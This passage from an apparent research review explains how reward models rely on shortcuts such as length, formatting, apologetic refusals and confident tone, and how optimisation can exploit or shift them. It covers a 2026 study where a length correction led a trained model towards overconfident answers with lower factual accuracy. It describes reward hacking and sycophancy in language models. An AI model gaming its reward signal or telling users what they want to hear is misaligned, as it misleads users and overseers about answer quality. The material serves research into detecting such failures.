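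*SteerRM* (2026) cites results from RM-Bench, a test of reward models, in which many models had close to chance accuracy on a hard setting that controls for style. This suggests that style influences the scores they assign, since controlling for it should not otherwise have reduced their accuracy so much.

Ravuru and Srivastava found shortcuts in RewardBench2 by applying the search stage of their method. Each question in this benchmark has a preferred answer and rejected ones. In one subset, length and formatting were the main signs of a rejected answer. In the safety subset, an apologetic refusal predicted the label with 100% precision. They ran no reward model on these data, so the results are evidence only of test-side correlation. A reward model that favours long, heavily formatted answers would lose accuracy on the first subset, while one that relies on apologies could gain accuracy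 on the safety subset.

### How optimisation changes the test data

A reward model's test data are unusual because they depend on the reward model itself. During training, the language model moves towards whatever answers score highly, and the reward model then has to score those. A common form of this training limits how far the language model can move from its starting point. If r is the score, the ideal result is

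$$p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\eta},$$

where $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability of answer y to request x, and a smaller η allows a larger change.

The worry is that this process seeks out answers on which the shortcut and quality disagree. A small example, which comes from none of these papers, shows how it can happen. Rate the quality and the length of each answer as -1, 0 or 1. The two ratings are equal for 60% of answers (20% at each level), one step apart for 32% and two steps apart for 8%, with each share divided equally among its combinations. Their correlation is 0.5. Now keep only the answers whose ratings add up to at least 1:

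| Quality | Length | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20% |
| 0 | 1 | 8% |
| 1 | 0 | 8% |

Among the selected answers, the correlation between quality and length is -0.29, because an answer that is middling on one gets in only if it is high on the other. A reward model that has learned to prefer length will tend to prefer the worse answers among them, although length was a good guide to quality in the original collection.

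However, optimisation doesn't always change the correlation. If quality and length follow a joint normal distribution and the score is a weighted sum of them, then under the formula above, optimisation shifts both averages but leaves the correlation unchanged. Problems can still arise if the answers become longer than any in the training data, because extra length may no longer go with quality at those lengths.

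*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when developers correct a reward model for one shortcut. It distinguishes the answers on which developers check a reward model (the audit distribution) from the answers a language model produces after optimisation (the policy-induced distribution).

One test applied a published length correction to five reward models. On a set of open-ended requests, it cut the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. A standard audit would count this as a success, but the figures pool answers to different requests, while optimisation chooses between answers to the same request. Among answers to the same request, the four strongest reward models ended with negative correlations, three of them larger in magnitude than before the correction. On mathematics problems, all five models ended with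 positive correlations, which were larger than before in the four strongest models.

The correction had a mixed effect on quality. The researchers used each corrected reward model to choose the best of several answers. On the open-ended requests, the results were worse than without the correction in two cases and better in two others. On the mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 3.6 points in one case. The test therefore shows that reliance on length depends on which answers are compared, but it shows failure only in some cases.

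In a second experiment, they trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, against a reward model's score minus a penalty for length. They ran each setting four times.

| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens, or word pieces) | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence that the model states | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
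| Accuracy on open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, stated confidence and factual accuracy stayed where they had been before training. Whatever shortcuts the reward model relied on, optimising against it did no measurable harm on these tests until the researchers added the penalty.

Lamparth and colleagues argue that the length penalty shifted training towards confidence instead of length, because expressing doubt takes words and reward models favour confident answers. Khani and Liang similarly found that removing one shortcut in classifiers increased reliance on another. But the penalty may also have cut useful content from the answers, which would lower factual accuracy even if the model had not learned a second shortcut. A run that penalised both stated confidence and length would help distinguish these explanations.

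They also prove that a developer who knows the true quality of every audit answer still can't use a score calculated from those answers alone to establish whether a correction removed a shortcut, shifted reliance to another one or overshot. In the proof, the reward model, the correction and the audit answers stay the same and only the starting language model varies. The outcome differs because optimisation produces different answers from each language model. The answers needed to judge the correction don't exist until someone optimises against the reward model, whereas a hospital can collect X-rays before it installs a classifier.

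The researchers surveyed 30 published corrections. Five lowered true quality in at least one setting, and none came with enough evidence to rule out a shift to another shortcut. Their standard is strict, since it requires that no other unwanted feature change at all. They recommend optimising at least two different language models against the corrected reward model, then measuring correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in the new answers.
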